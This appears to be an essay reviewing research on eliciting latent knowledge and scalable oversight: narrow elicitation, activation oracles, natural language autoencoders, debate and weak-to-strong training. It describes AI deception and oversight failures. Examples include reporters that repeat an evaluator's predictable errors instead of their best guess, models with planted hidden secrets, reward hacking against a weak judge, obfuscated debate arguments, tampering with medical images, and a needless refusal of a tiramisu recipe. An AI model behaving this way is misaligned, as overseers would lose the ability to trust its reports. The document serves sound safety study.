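Christiano and colleagues avoid much of this problem by limiting which questions the AI has to answer. In what they call narrow elicitation, a question must already mean something to the person who asks it, and the right answer must be clear to anyone who understood what was happening. The AI therefore doesn't have to explain any new concepts.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of people who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, but whose AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real is behind the pattern that these people explain by miasma. If a terrorist had instead poisoned everyone on the guest list, the AI should say that miasma was not the cause. It could give both answers without teaching anyone about viruses. Christiano and colleagues admit that the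 boundaries are fuzzy here, because miasma is such a poor concept.

In another example, somebody has filled Bob's brain with tiny machines that control what he says. Alice asks Bob for a random number, and the machines make him say "7". The AI may attribute this to chance, since people have no better explanation of why somebody picks 7. But if Alice asks for the capital of France and the machines make Bob say "Paris", the AI would be plainly wrong to say that he remembered it from school. People have an explanation for that answer, and here that explanation is false.

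So the AI may leave out whatever people would treat as noise, but it must not confirm a familiar but false explanation. Christiano and colleagues think this could be enough for safety, because if AI systems keep people alive, healthy and free to learn, people can leave the harder questions to their wiser future selves. Similarly, an airline can keep passengers safe without understanding w if the AI honestly reports whether the engine will fail.

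But questions about consequences cover only the consequences that somebody thinks to ask about. If the airline asks about failures within a year, an honest "no" doesn't rule out a failure after 13 months. People can add questions about dangers they can imagine, but they may not think to ask about a danger that depends on an unfamiliar concept.

Christiano and colleagues describe a harm that even a long list of harms could miss. Someone who wants more paperclips in the world chooses a ten-second advertisement with great skill. Five years after seeing it, a viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. Nobody has injured or threatened the viewer, who can look back over the five years without noticing anything wrong. The advertisement worked for reasons that people have no concepts for, and narrow elicitation doesn't distinguish such a plan from noise.

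One suggestion is to compare what happened with what might have happened. Suppose the viewer could have seen any of a thousand advertisements and had no preference among them beforehand. If the AI predicts that 999 of them would have left the viewer indifferent to paperclips, the actual outcome looks suspicious, even though nobody understands how the advertisement worked.

Christiano and colleagues also give a case where the comparison misleads. Suppose people reason well only in air of a certain composition and slowly go mad in most other mixtures. Sanity is then the unusual outcome across all possible mixtures. Their proposed fix is to favour conditions similar to those humans are adapted to. The approach also needs honest answers about events that never took place, and they call it only their current best guess.

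### What the impossibility theorem proves

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) expresses the informal argument about the two reporters mathematically, using causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, circles stand for facts about the world, squares for an AI's decisions, and diamonds for the score the AI is trained to raise. An arrow between two circles means that one fact influences the other, and an arrow into a square means that the AI has that information when it decides.

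In their main example, an AI answers questions about the weather using a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers see the same report. Sunshine affects the measurements but isn't in the report, so there is no arrow from sunshine to the AI's decision. There is no arrow from sunshine to the score either, because the developers cannot reward an answer according to whether the sun was shining.

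A variable is *observable* for the person making a decision if the diagram has an arrow from the variable to that decision. Otherwise it is *latent*, so the same variable can be latent for one person and observable for another. Neptune is too faint to see with the naked eye, but astronomers inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Neptune remained latent for all of them until the night of 23–24 September 1846, when Johann Galle saw it through a telescope and corrected its calculated position by one degree. In the diagram, the telescope adds an arrow from Neptune to Galle's decision.

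Another example is a drone that finds its way with a camera and a laser scanner, which records the drone's surroundings as a set of points. The people in charge receive the same data as the AI but can't interpret the points, so the AI may have a much better idea of the size and shape of nearby objects. The diagram still shows the points as observable for the people, because "observable" means only that they receive the data.

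Neptune is a clear case of a perceptual limit. The scanner is harder to classify, but it is more like ultrasound on an oscilloscope than a missing concept, because people know what shape and distance are, and a program could redraw the points as a picture. In both examples, people would understand the answer if they had it.

Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the AI's own best guess. If the question is about a variable Y and the AI observes o, the answer y is honest when

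P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | o) for every other possible answer ŷ,

where P is the probability in the AI's model of the world. A truthful answer is simply one that is correct. A football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time can honestly repeat a call that happens to be wrong. For an AI with enough information and a good enough model, honest and truthful answers coincide, so it might seem sufficient to reward correct answers.

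Their theorems explain why that can fail. Suppose the person evaluating the AI's answers during training sometimes makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict. Then, under some technical conditions, every AI that gets the best possible score is dishonest, because it gives the evaluator's answer when that answer differs from its own best guess.

Even perfect feedback in training doesn't guarantee that an AI will report what it knows. If an engineer correctly labels every example used to train an AI to judge computer code, the AI could learn to give either the right verdict or the verdict the engineer would give. Both goals lead to the same answers throughout training. But when a program has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, an AI with the first goal would report the flaw if it could find it, while an AI with the second would not. If the training procedure selects only for performance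 in training, it may produce either AI.

The theorem shows only that this kind of training cannot guarantee an honest AI, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't show that an honest AI is impossible, or even unlikely. Real training procedures also favour some solutions over others with equal scores, although nobody has shown that they favour the honest one. Christiano and colleagues' penalty for complexity was an attempt to make them do so. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to give feedback on more than the AI's behaviour, but they offer no solution.

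More importantly for features beyond human concepts, Friedl and colleagues explicitly set ontology mismatch aside. Their proof assumes that the AI's model contains the same variables as the real environment, and that every question names one of them in a language the AI and its developers share. The AI in the code example may deceive the engineer even though both know what a flaw is, so people would face this difficulty even if they and the AI had the same concepts.

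A conceptual gap makes the problem worse. The definition of honesty uses the probability that the AI assigns to Y. If Y isn't in the AI's model, there is no such probability until somebody specifies a translation, and Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would mean in that case. If the AI has a variable that people lack, such as w, no question names it, so the AI could answer every question honestly without ever mentioning it.

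### Reading knowledge from activations

Researchers have also tried to read a model's knowledge directly from its activations, so they don't have to trust its answers. A language model produces probable text, which can differ from what the model has learned. *Article review discovering latent knowledge Burns Ye et al* gives the extreme example of an AI that writes, in Danish, that it doesn't speak Danish.

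In 2022 Collin Burns and three co-authors looked for representations of truth inside language models without using labels for which statements were true. They compared a model's activations on pairs of opposite answers to a question and found directions that correlate with the truth. Burns has argued that such methods should also work on superhuman systems. One reason for doubt is that a person who believes one answer will disbelieve its opposite, so a direction that represents human opinion could also give the two answers opposite values. *Still no lie detector for language models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) criticizes the method.

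*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models that researchers trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A simple classifier using activations from the middle layers could usually recover the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew the right answers, so the result doesn't show that the method would work for knowledge humans have no concept for.

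More recent tools give their answers in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of a language model to answer questions about the original's activations. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholders. If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v is an activation from the original model, they replace h with

h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

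which adds v after scaling it to the same length as h. The oracle then answers in ordinary language. It learned to do this from about a million examples, which included questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words before or after a passage.

The researchers tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. In one test, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another test, models followed a coded instruction while hiding it, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. The researchers also trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the oracles activations from a text that contained only a person's name.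 The oracles for open models found details such as a favourite food about 14% of the time, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35% of the time.

These oracles often guess wrong, and their training did not teach them to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) mentions a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

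Training can also teach an oracle to omit information. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on a model with a secret word could make it worse at naming that word, the opposite of what they expected. For models that were trained purely on the word game and gave hints, an ordinary oracle named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. A classifier could still detect the word inside the oracle, so the oracle had received the information but did not report it, possibly because the secret was present throughout its training and mentioning it never helped distinguish one example from another.

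Bersia and Gaintseva noticed the omission because they had chosen the words. If an oracle's answers left out a variable with no human name, nobody would know what was missing.

### Can words carry an unnamed variable?

An activation oracle learns from questions whose answers are already available as text. The natural language autoencoder seems better suited to unfamiliar knowledge, because it doesn't need anyone to supply the right answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. A verbaliser turns an activation h into a description in words, and a reconstructor turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards them for making ĥ close to h. The researchers measure success by

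1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Part of the missing 20% to 40% reflects incomplete learning, because the score was still rising with more training. The rest could be noise, or ordinary information that didn't fit into a short description, so the gap need not contain any knowledge that words cannot express.

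A high score doesn't guarantee that the words mean what they seem to mean, either. Before the main training, the researchers fine-tune both models on summaries that Claude wrote. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on a small language model in which Claude wrote deliberately false descriptions instead. After training, 99.3% of the autoencoder's statements about the text were implausible, but it scored 0.68, close to the 0.70 of a normally trained one. Even for the normally trained autoencoder, only 7.6% of statements were plausible, down from 21% before the main training.

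The false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and much of the useful information may be in that word and a few other accurate details. Alternatively, the reconstructor may learn to decode patterns in the false statements. If so, an autoencoder could also use ordinary words as a code for a variable that people have no concept for, and the reconstructor would recover that variable from text that a human would read only as an odd description of a recipe.

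Larger models do better. The descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6 were plausible about a text's theme 64% of the time, but about details only 24% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur and check them by other means. For example, a description of Opus 4.6's activations suggested that it planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

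The researchers also used the descriptions to find cases where Claude seemed to believe that it was being tested but didn't say so. Nobody can observe what a model believes, so they checked whether the descriptions changed as expected. The descriptions mentioned testing more often for actual tests than for real use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. This is a sensible check, but it requires investigators to have a concept of the belief, so that they know which inputs should produce it.

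Some questions restrict the answer even further. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an activation oracle whether a model believes it is in "evaluation" or "deployment", and one version of the question allows only those two words as answers. In that version, the oracle would have to choose one of them even if the model sorted its situations in some other way.

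None of these tests involved knowledge that humans have no name for. The secrets were words, instructions, a user's gender or a person's favourite food, and investigators could describe the beliefs. Researchers chose these examples because they needed to know the right answer to mark the tool's answer. The AlphaZero trial came closer, because the ideas researchers tried to teach had no agreed names. But the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves, and nobody asked AlphaZero to report the ideas behind them.

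## What can an overseer do about each kind of gap?

Nobody can yet guarantee that an AI will honestly report what it knows, so overseers need other grounds for accepting or rejecting its conclusions. For example, a radiologist might have to approve a diagnosis that depends on something in an X-ray that humans can't see, and a chess coach might have to approve a move that depends on a concept no human player has.

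### The radiologist and the coach

An AI marks a spot on a chest X-ray and reports an early tumour. The radiologist looks again and still sees nothing. About 2% of patients like this one have such a tumour. Past cases show that the AI detects 90% of these tumours and raises a false alarm for 5% of patients without one. Of 1,000 such patients, 20 would have a tumour, and the AI would flag 18 of them. It would also flag 49 of the 980 without one. The chance that a flagged patient has a tumour is therefore 18 in 67, or about 27%.

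That is high enough to justify a CT scan but not surgery, so the radiologist can approve the scan without accepting the diagnosis. They can also request an X-ray from another machine. If the AI no longer reports a tumour, it may have been responding to the first machine rather than the patient. If a biopsy of the right spot finds healthy tissue, the radiologist can reject the diagnosis. But if the tumour is too small for any other test to find, they can only act on the AI's record or wait.

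The coach can already see every piece, so a better picture would not help. The program recommends that the coach's player give up a bishop for more space. The coach can ask for the opponent's best reply, then the program's answer to it, and so on. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes this method for the board game Go. Only someone about as strong as the program could judge its move directly, but if a second copy of the program plays against it until the game ends, even a novice can see who won.

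If the opponent wins these games, the coach can reject the move. Even if the program wins, the coach can reject it, because the player may be unable to find the next 30 moves without the program's help. But the coach cannot judge which other positions call for the same idea, so they have to keep asking the program.

Overseers can also do harm by overruling an AI that is better than they are. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, the team typically did worse than the AI. The review's most recent studies, from 2022 and 2023, showed no overall effect in either direction.

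### Better instruments, and who controls them

When the gap is perceptual, an AI can help by directing people to the right evidence. Irving and colleagues tested a simple version with handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole digit, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, but the program arguing for the correct digit won 88.9% of the debates.

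The dishonest program had to choose its false answer before the debate began. When it could change its answer during the debate, the honest program won only 74.4% of the time. For the same reason, the radiologist should record exactly where the AI locates the tumour before ordering the CT scan.

The programs could not reveal black pixels, so the honest program could not show a black gap where an 8 would have a white stroke. This is probably why the judge often mistook a 5 for an 8. Similarly, the radiologist needs measurements that could count against the diagnosis, not just ones that could support it.

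The programs in this experiment could not fake a pixel, but an AI might influence what a medical instrument shows. If the AI that made the diagnosis also sharpens the X-ray, it might add a faint shadow where it expects a tumour, and the radiologist would mistake the shadow for independent evidence. A fixed formula that increases contrast the same way for every patient avoids this problem, and a scan that the AI does not process is better still.

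An AI can also mislead people with accurate readings by choosing which ones they see. If a healthy patient has 50 independent measurements, each with a 5% chance of looking abnormal, at least one will look abnormal 92% of the time. The radiologist should therefore choose the measurements in advance or see all of them.

Interpretability tools are instruments too, and training can make them unreliable. Developers might use such a tool to reward a network for reaching its decisions in the right way. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* quotes a warning that this could produce a network that only appears to do so when examined with the tool.

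### Can people learn the machine's concept?

The coach would depend less on the program if people could learn its idea. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for machine concepts. They accept that naming a concept isn't the same as understanding it, but a name lets people discuss the concept and combine it with other ideas. They answer the objection that existing words could describe any machine concept by arguing that such descriptions might be long and cumbersome, as if people had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one.

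A new name may also discourage people from assuming that a machine's concept matches a human one. OpenAI researchers once found a "sentiment neuron" that distinguished positive from negative reviews fairly well. Hewitt and colleagues would give the neuron's concept a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in unknown ways.

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. To teach it a new word, the researchers add a new list and adjust only those numbers until prompts containing the word produce the intended kind of answer.

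The researchers used this method to create a word for the kind of answer that Gemma, an open language model, scores highly. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained the word on the best and worst ones. Gemma then gave its own answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5 when prompted for extremely "good" answers in this sense, and 3.2 when prompted for the opposite. In one answer of the second kind, Gemma refused to give a recipe for tiramisu, citing hazardous ingredients. The answers that Gemma scored lowest were often refusals.

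In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) then asked Gemma what seven new words meant. A second model summarised its replies as a description. The researchers tested each description by putting it in the prompt instead of the new word. In the table, 0% means that Gemma answered as usual, and 100% means that its answers showed the property as strongly as the training examples did.

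| What the new word stands for | New word | Description | Gemma's first synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers of one sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering answers | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Average for all seven words | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The descriptions often worked almost as well as the words, but this test measures their effect on a machine, not whether people understand them. When the researchers asked for synonyms of a word for one-sentence answers, Gemma produced "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also made another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, give much shorter answers. Few people would guess that "lack" means "brief", so a program could likewise give the coach a description of its chess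 idea that works on a machine but makes no sense to the coach.

People already had concepts for nearly everything these words stood for. The closest thing to a machine concept was the property of being an answer that a stronger model would be more likely to give than Gemma's usual one. Gemma produced answers with this property 67% of the time when the prompt used a new word for it, and 28% of the time when the prompt gave five examples instead. The word gave people some control over the property but didn't explain it to them.

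An overseer might learn more about a model's concept by talking with the model than by learning a word for the concept. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) imagine a chess program that finds out what a player already knows, sets puzzles slightly beyond that level and answers questions. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas had no such help. Kim and colleagues have not tested this proposal, and they concede that it relies on a cooperative AI and would be less suitable for one that might be deceptive.

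### Can people pass a machine's discovery on?

An idea that only one champion understands does little for oversight, because other people still can't check it. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann et al., 2025) tested whether people could pass on a strategy that a machine had found.

In one experiment, 1,155 participants played a game in which they made ten moves through a network of nodes, gaining or losing points with each move. Most people chose the largest immediate reward at each move, which could earn them at most 2,000 points. A better strategy was to lose 50 points three times to reach links worth 400 each, for a maximum of 2,650. A program discovered this strategy after a few minutes of training.

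The researchers formed 30 groups, each with five "generations" of eight players. In half of the groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were copies of the program. Players in later generations saw the scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from and watched that player's moves.

None of the 195 people in the first generation found the better strategy. In all 15 groups that started with the program, at least one person in the next generation learned it. Nine of those groups still had it in the last generation, after four rounds of people learning from earlier players. In each generation that could learn from others, about 30% to 50% of the people in these groups described the strategy in writing, so many of them were not just copying moves.

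This is the best evidence that a machine's discovery can become human knowledge, but the strategy was easy to put into words. "Accept a loss now for a larger gain later" uses only concepts everyone has. The players could understand the strategy but had trouble finding it. In pilot experiments, people could not learn or pass on strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves. An idea that depends on dozens of small considerations, like the irregular weights of unit B, might be just as hard to teach.

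Learners also knew whom to copy because chess players have ratings. It is much harder to tell which of two doctors has learned to recognise a tumour that no other test can confirm.

### Debate and smaller questions

The coach could test the move without learning the program's idea, because a second copy of the program could attack the move. Irving and colleagues propose using the same approach for questions in general. Two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and training rewards each AI only for winning. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

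A debate can settle a question too large for the judge to examine in full. Suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, are debating, and Alice claims there are seven primes below 16 when there are six.

1. Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. She claims four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15.
2. Bob disputes the second half. Alice divides it again, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15.
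3. Bob disputes the last four numbers. Alice claims one prime in 12 and 13 and one in 14 and 15.
4. Bob disputes the last pair, so Alice has to say which number is prime. She says 15.
5. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

The judge only had to add small numbers and check one possible prime. For a billion numbers, 30 such divisions would be enough. Irving and colleagues generalise this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require. Without a debate, a judge with limited time can check an AI's answers to problems in the class NP. With a perfectly played debate, the same judge can handle problems in PSPACE, a class that is believed to be much larger and includes choosing the best move in a game of limited length. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that, in theory, the judge needs to inspect very little of the debate, even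 for complex tasks.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a related method called factored cognition, in which a person breaks a hard task into parts small enough to solve. AI assistants could then take over many of the parts.

Hubinger suggested that an overseer with this kind of help might avoid the final drop in Olah's curve. Networks might then keep getting easier to understand, or level off and stay easy to understand.

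### Does assistance work in practice?

Debate has helped some people change their minds. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject. At first, 41.3% chose correctly. After they read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, 57.6% did. A comparison group talked to a single AI that argued for one of the statements, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

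The gain from debate was statistically significant, but the final score was not much better than tossing a coin. Groups that combined several people's answers by weighted voting did better, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%. The results for weaker AI judges were mixed.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate about one statement helped people judge a different statement on the same subject. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference was not significant. So there is little evidence yet that debates teach people something they can apply more widely, as the coach would need them to.

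Simpler kinds of help have been less effective. Recchia and colleagues told people that an AI was right most of the time, then showed half of them its arguments for both possible answers to each question. These arguments helped when the AI was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people who researched an AI's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

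Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a weaker AI judge assess answers to programming and logic problems. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, where the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the criticisms for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge treated its objections as testimony instead of checking them.

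Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests a problem for conceptual gaps. If a critic says an input will crash a program, a programmer can run that input to check. But if a critic objects to a chess move using an idea the coach doesn't have, the coach can only take the critic's word for it, unless the critic can also show how to win against the move.

### Can every part be put in human concepts?

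People cannot answer a question they don't understand, however small it is, but debate theory usually assumes that the judge can answer any small question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for example, represents human judgment as an "oracle" that returns yes or no for each question.

An overseer may not always need to understand the concept. Irving and colleagues consider a debate about a proof in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. The argument could end with this step: this object is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, there is only one forgetful functor, and it has only one left adjoint, so there is only one such object. A judge who doesn't know what a "left adjoint" or a "forgetful functor" is can still see that the conclusion follows. But if the AIs disagree about whether there is only one forgetful functor, the judge needs further steps that lead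 to something they can check.

Unit B is similar. Two AIs that disagree about whether it fires on a grid can split the sum of the weights into smaller sums until they disagree about a single addition. The judge can check that addition without a concept for what B detects. But if B is part of a network that controls a power station, the judge also wants to know whether the pattern is dangerous, and arithmetic can't answer that.

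Arguments can also be too long to check even when each part is clear. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes obfuscated arguments, in which the dishonest AI builds a long, complicated chain of reasoning that the honest AI can't refute briefly. The honest AI may be able to detect that the conclusion is false without being able to identify which step is wrong.

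Hubinger's assisted overseer could be a person who understands more because AI assistants have reduced the network's concepts to things a person can check. It could also be a team in which the assistants can explain those concepts only to each other. That team may understand the network perfectly, but its human member still has to trust the assistants.

### Training on weak supervision

Perhaps people don't need to check difficult answers if training on easier or less reliable judgments gives an AI the right goal. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues tested this by training strong models (students) on labels from weaker ones (teachers). The students avoided some of their teachers' mistakes. One explanation is that the student already has the relevant concept, and applying it is simpler than imitating scattered errors. Students recovered more of the right answers when they first had extra training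 on unlabeled material related to the task, which supports this explanation.

Consistent errors are harder to avoid because the student can learn their pattern. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on difficult mathematics problems, using a weaker model to judge its solutions. The student reached 72.6% accuracy on held-out problems, while the judge could solve only 66.7% of them itself. With further training, the student learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell.

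Adding a critic to argue against each solution raised peak accuracy to 74.7% and greatly delayed the decline that followed. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed 45% of the gap. The critic needed strict word limits, because critics in early experiments learned to win almost every debate by writing at length. The researchers used the correct answers to measure accuracy, so overseers without them would not know when to stop training.

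In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) include a description of the evaluator in each training example. After training, they describe a better evaluator than any in the examples, hoping the model will behave as that evaluator would want.

In one experiment, researchers trained a language model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with the perspective behind it, such as "strong conservative". They then asked it to write for an "unbiased" evaluator. It treated opposing political views even-handedly in 64.8% of the tests, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels. Randomly assigned labels gave no improvement. The original model had scored 82.0% before any training on the articles, so the method prevented just under half of the drop.

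In another experiment, a model had to decide whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. Training sometimes rewarded it more for agreeing with a wrong answer than for correcting it, and a label showed how suggestible the evaluator was. For an evaluator labelled 0% suggestible, the model agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. But three of nine training runs did not produce this improvement.

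Harris and colleagues knew how their evaluators were biased and could describe that bias in the labels. Their models also already had some idea of addition and political balance. People who approve harmful plans because they lack a concept can't describe that mistake in a label. They could still describe an evaluator who understands everything that matters, but nobody has shown that a model would then use its own knowledge instead of imagining a very well-informed human. Honest reporters differ from human-simulating reporters in the same way.

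### Judging by results

People can often judge a decision they don't understand by its results. A chess player can try a move in casual games before using it in an important match, and each game shows within hours whether the move worked. The radiologist may wait years to learn whether a tumour would have grown. By then, the hospital may have replaced the AI, so the result would be about a system it no longer uses.

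Checking for a rare harm takes many cases. If 30,000 patients receive a treatment and none suffers a certain harm, doctors can be about 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. A hospital that treats 300 such patients a year would need a century to collect that evidence. If a harm could affect everyone at once, people might have no chance to correct the mistake after it first occurs.

Some harms never appear in the records because people have no category for them. Suppose a treatment causes a type of fatigue that no questionnaire distinguishes from ordinary tiredness. Tired patients are common, so a small increase would attract little attention, and the treatment could look safe after a million cases. The AI might be able to predict this fatigue precisely, but training that rewarded only recorded outcomes would give it no reason to report the fatigue.

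### Does the overseer need to understand?

One argument against requiring understanding is that people already trust experts they can't follow. Passengers rarely know how a plane stays in the air, and juries decide cases using scientific evidence they could not have produced. In some ways, an AI is easier to test than a human expert. A hospital can run it on 10,000 old X-rays in an afternoon, or show it the same X-ray repeatedly, changing one detail each time. If the AI finds tumours that nobody else can, requiring the radiologist to understand every cue could also lead to deaths.

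A patient who can't follow a surgeon's reasoning depends on other surgeons, who share the surgeon's concepts and can notice bad work, give a second opinion or testify in court. The surgeon can also lose their licence. If an AI's reasons match no human concept, no human expert can review them. A second copy of the AI is a poor substitute because it will probably share the first one's mistakes, and a separately trained AI might share some of them too. A court could still fine the company that built the AI, but negligence would be hard to prove if no witness could explain what went wrong.

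Kim and colleagues also think people should try to understand AI for its own sake, so that they don't fall further behind as AI improves.

The radiologist's trust in the AI is fairly close to ordinary trust in an expert. Every doctor knows what a tumour is, and later tests can often show whether the AI was right. The coach understands less but can play out the game to check the AI, and a mistake loses only a match.

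An official who has to approve an economic plan based on a pattern that no economist recognises is in a worse position than either. The plan's effects might take 20 years to appear. The official can ask the AI for predictions that economists can check sooner, have separately trained AIs argue against the plan, and start with a small trial that is easy to reverse. If the main benefits or harms appear only when the whole country adopts the plan, the official must eventually either trust reasons that nobody can explain or give up whatever it would have achieved.
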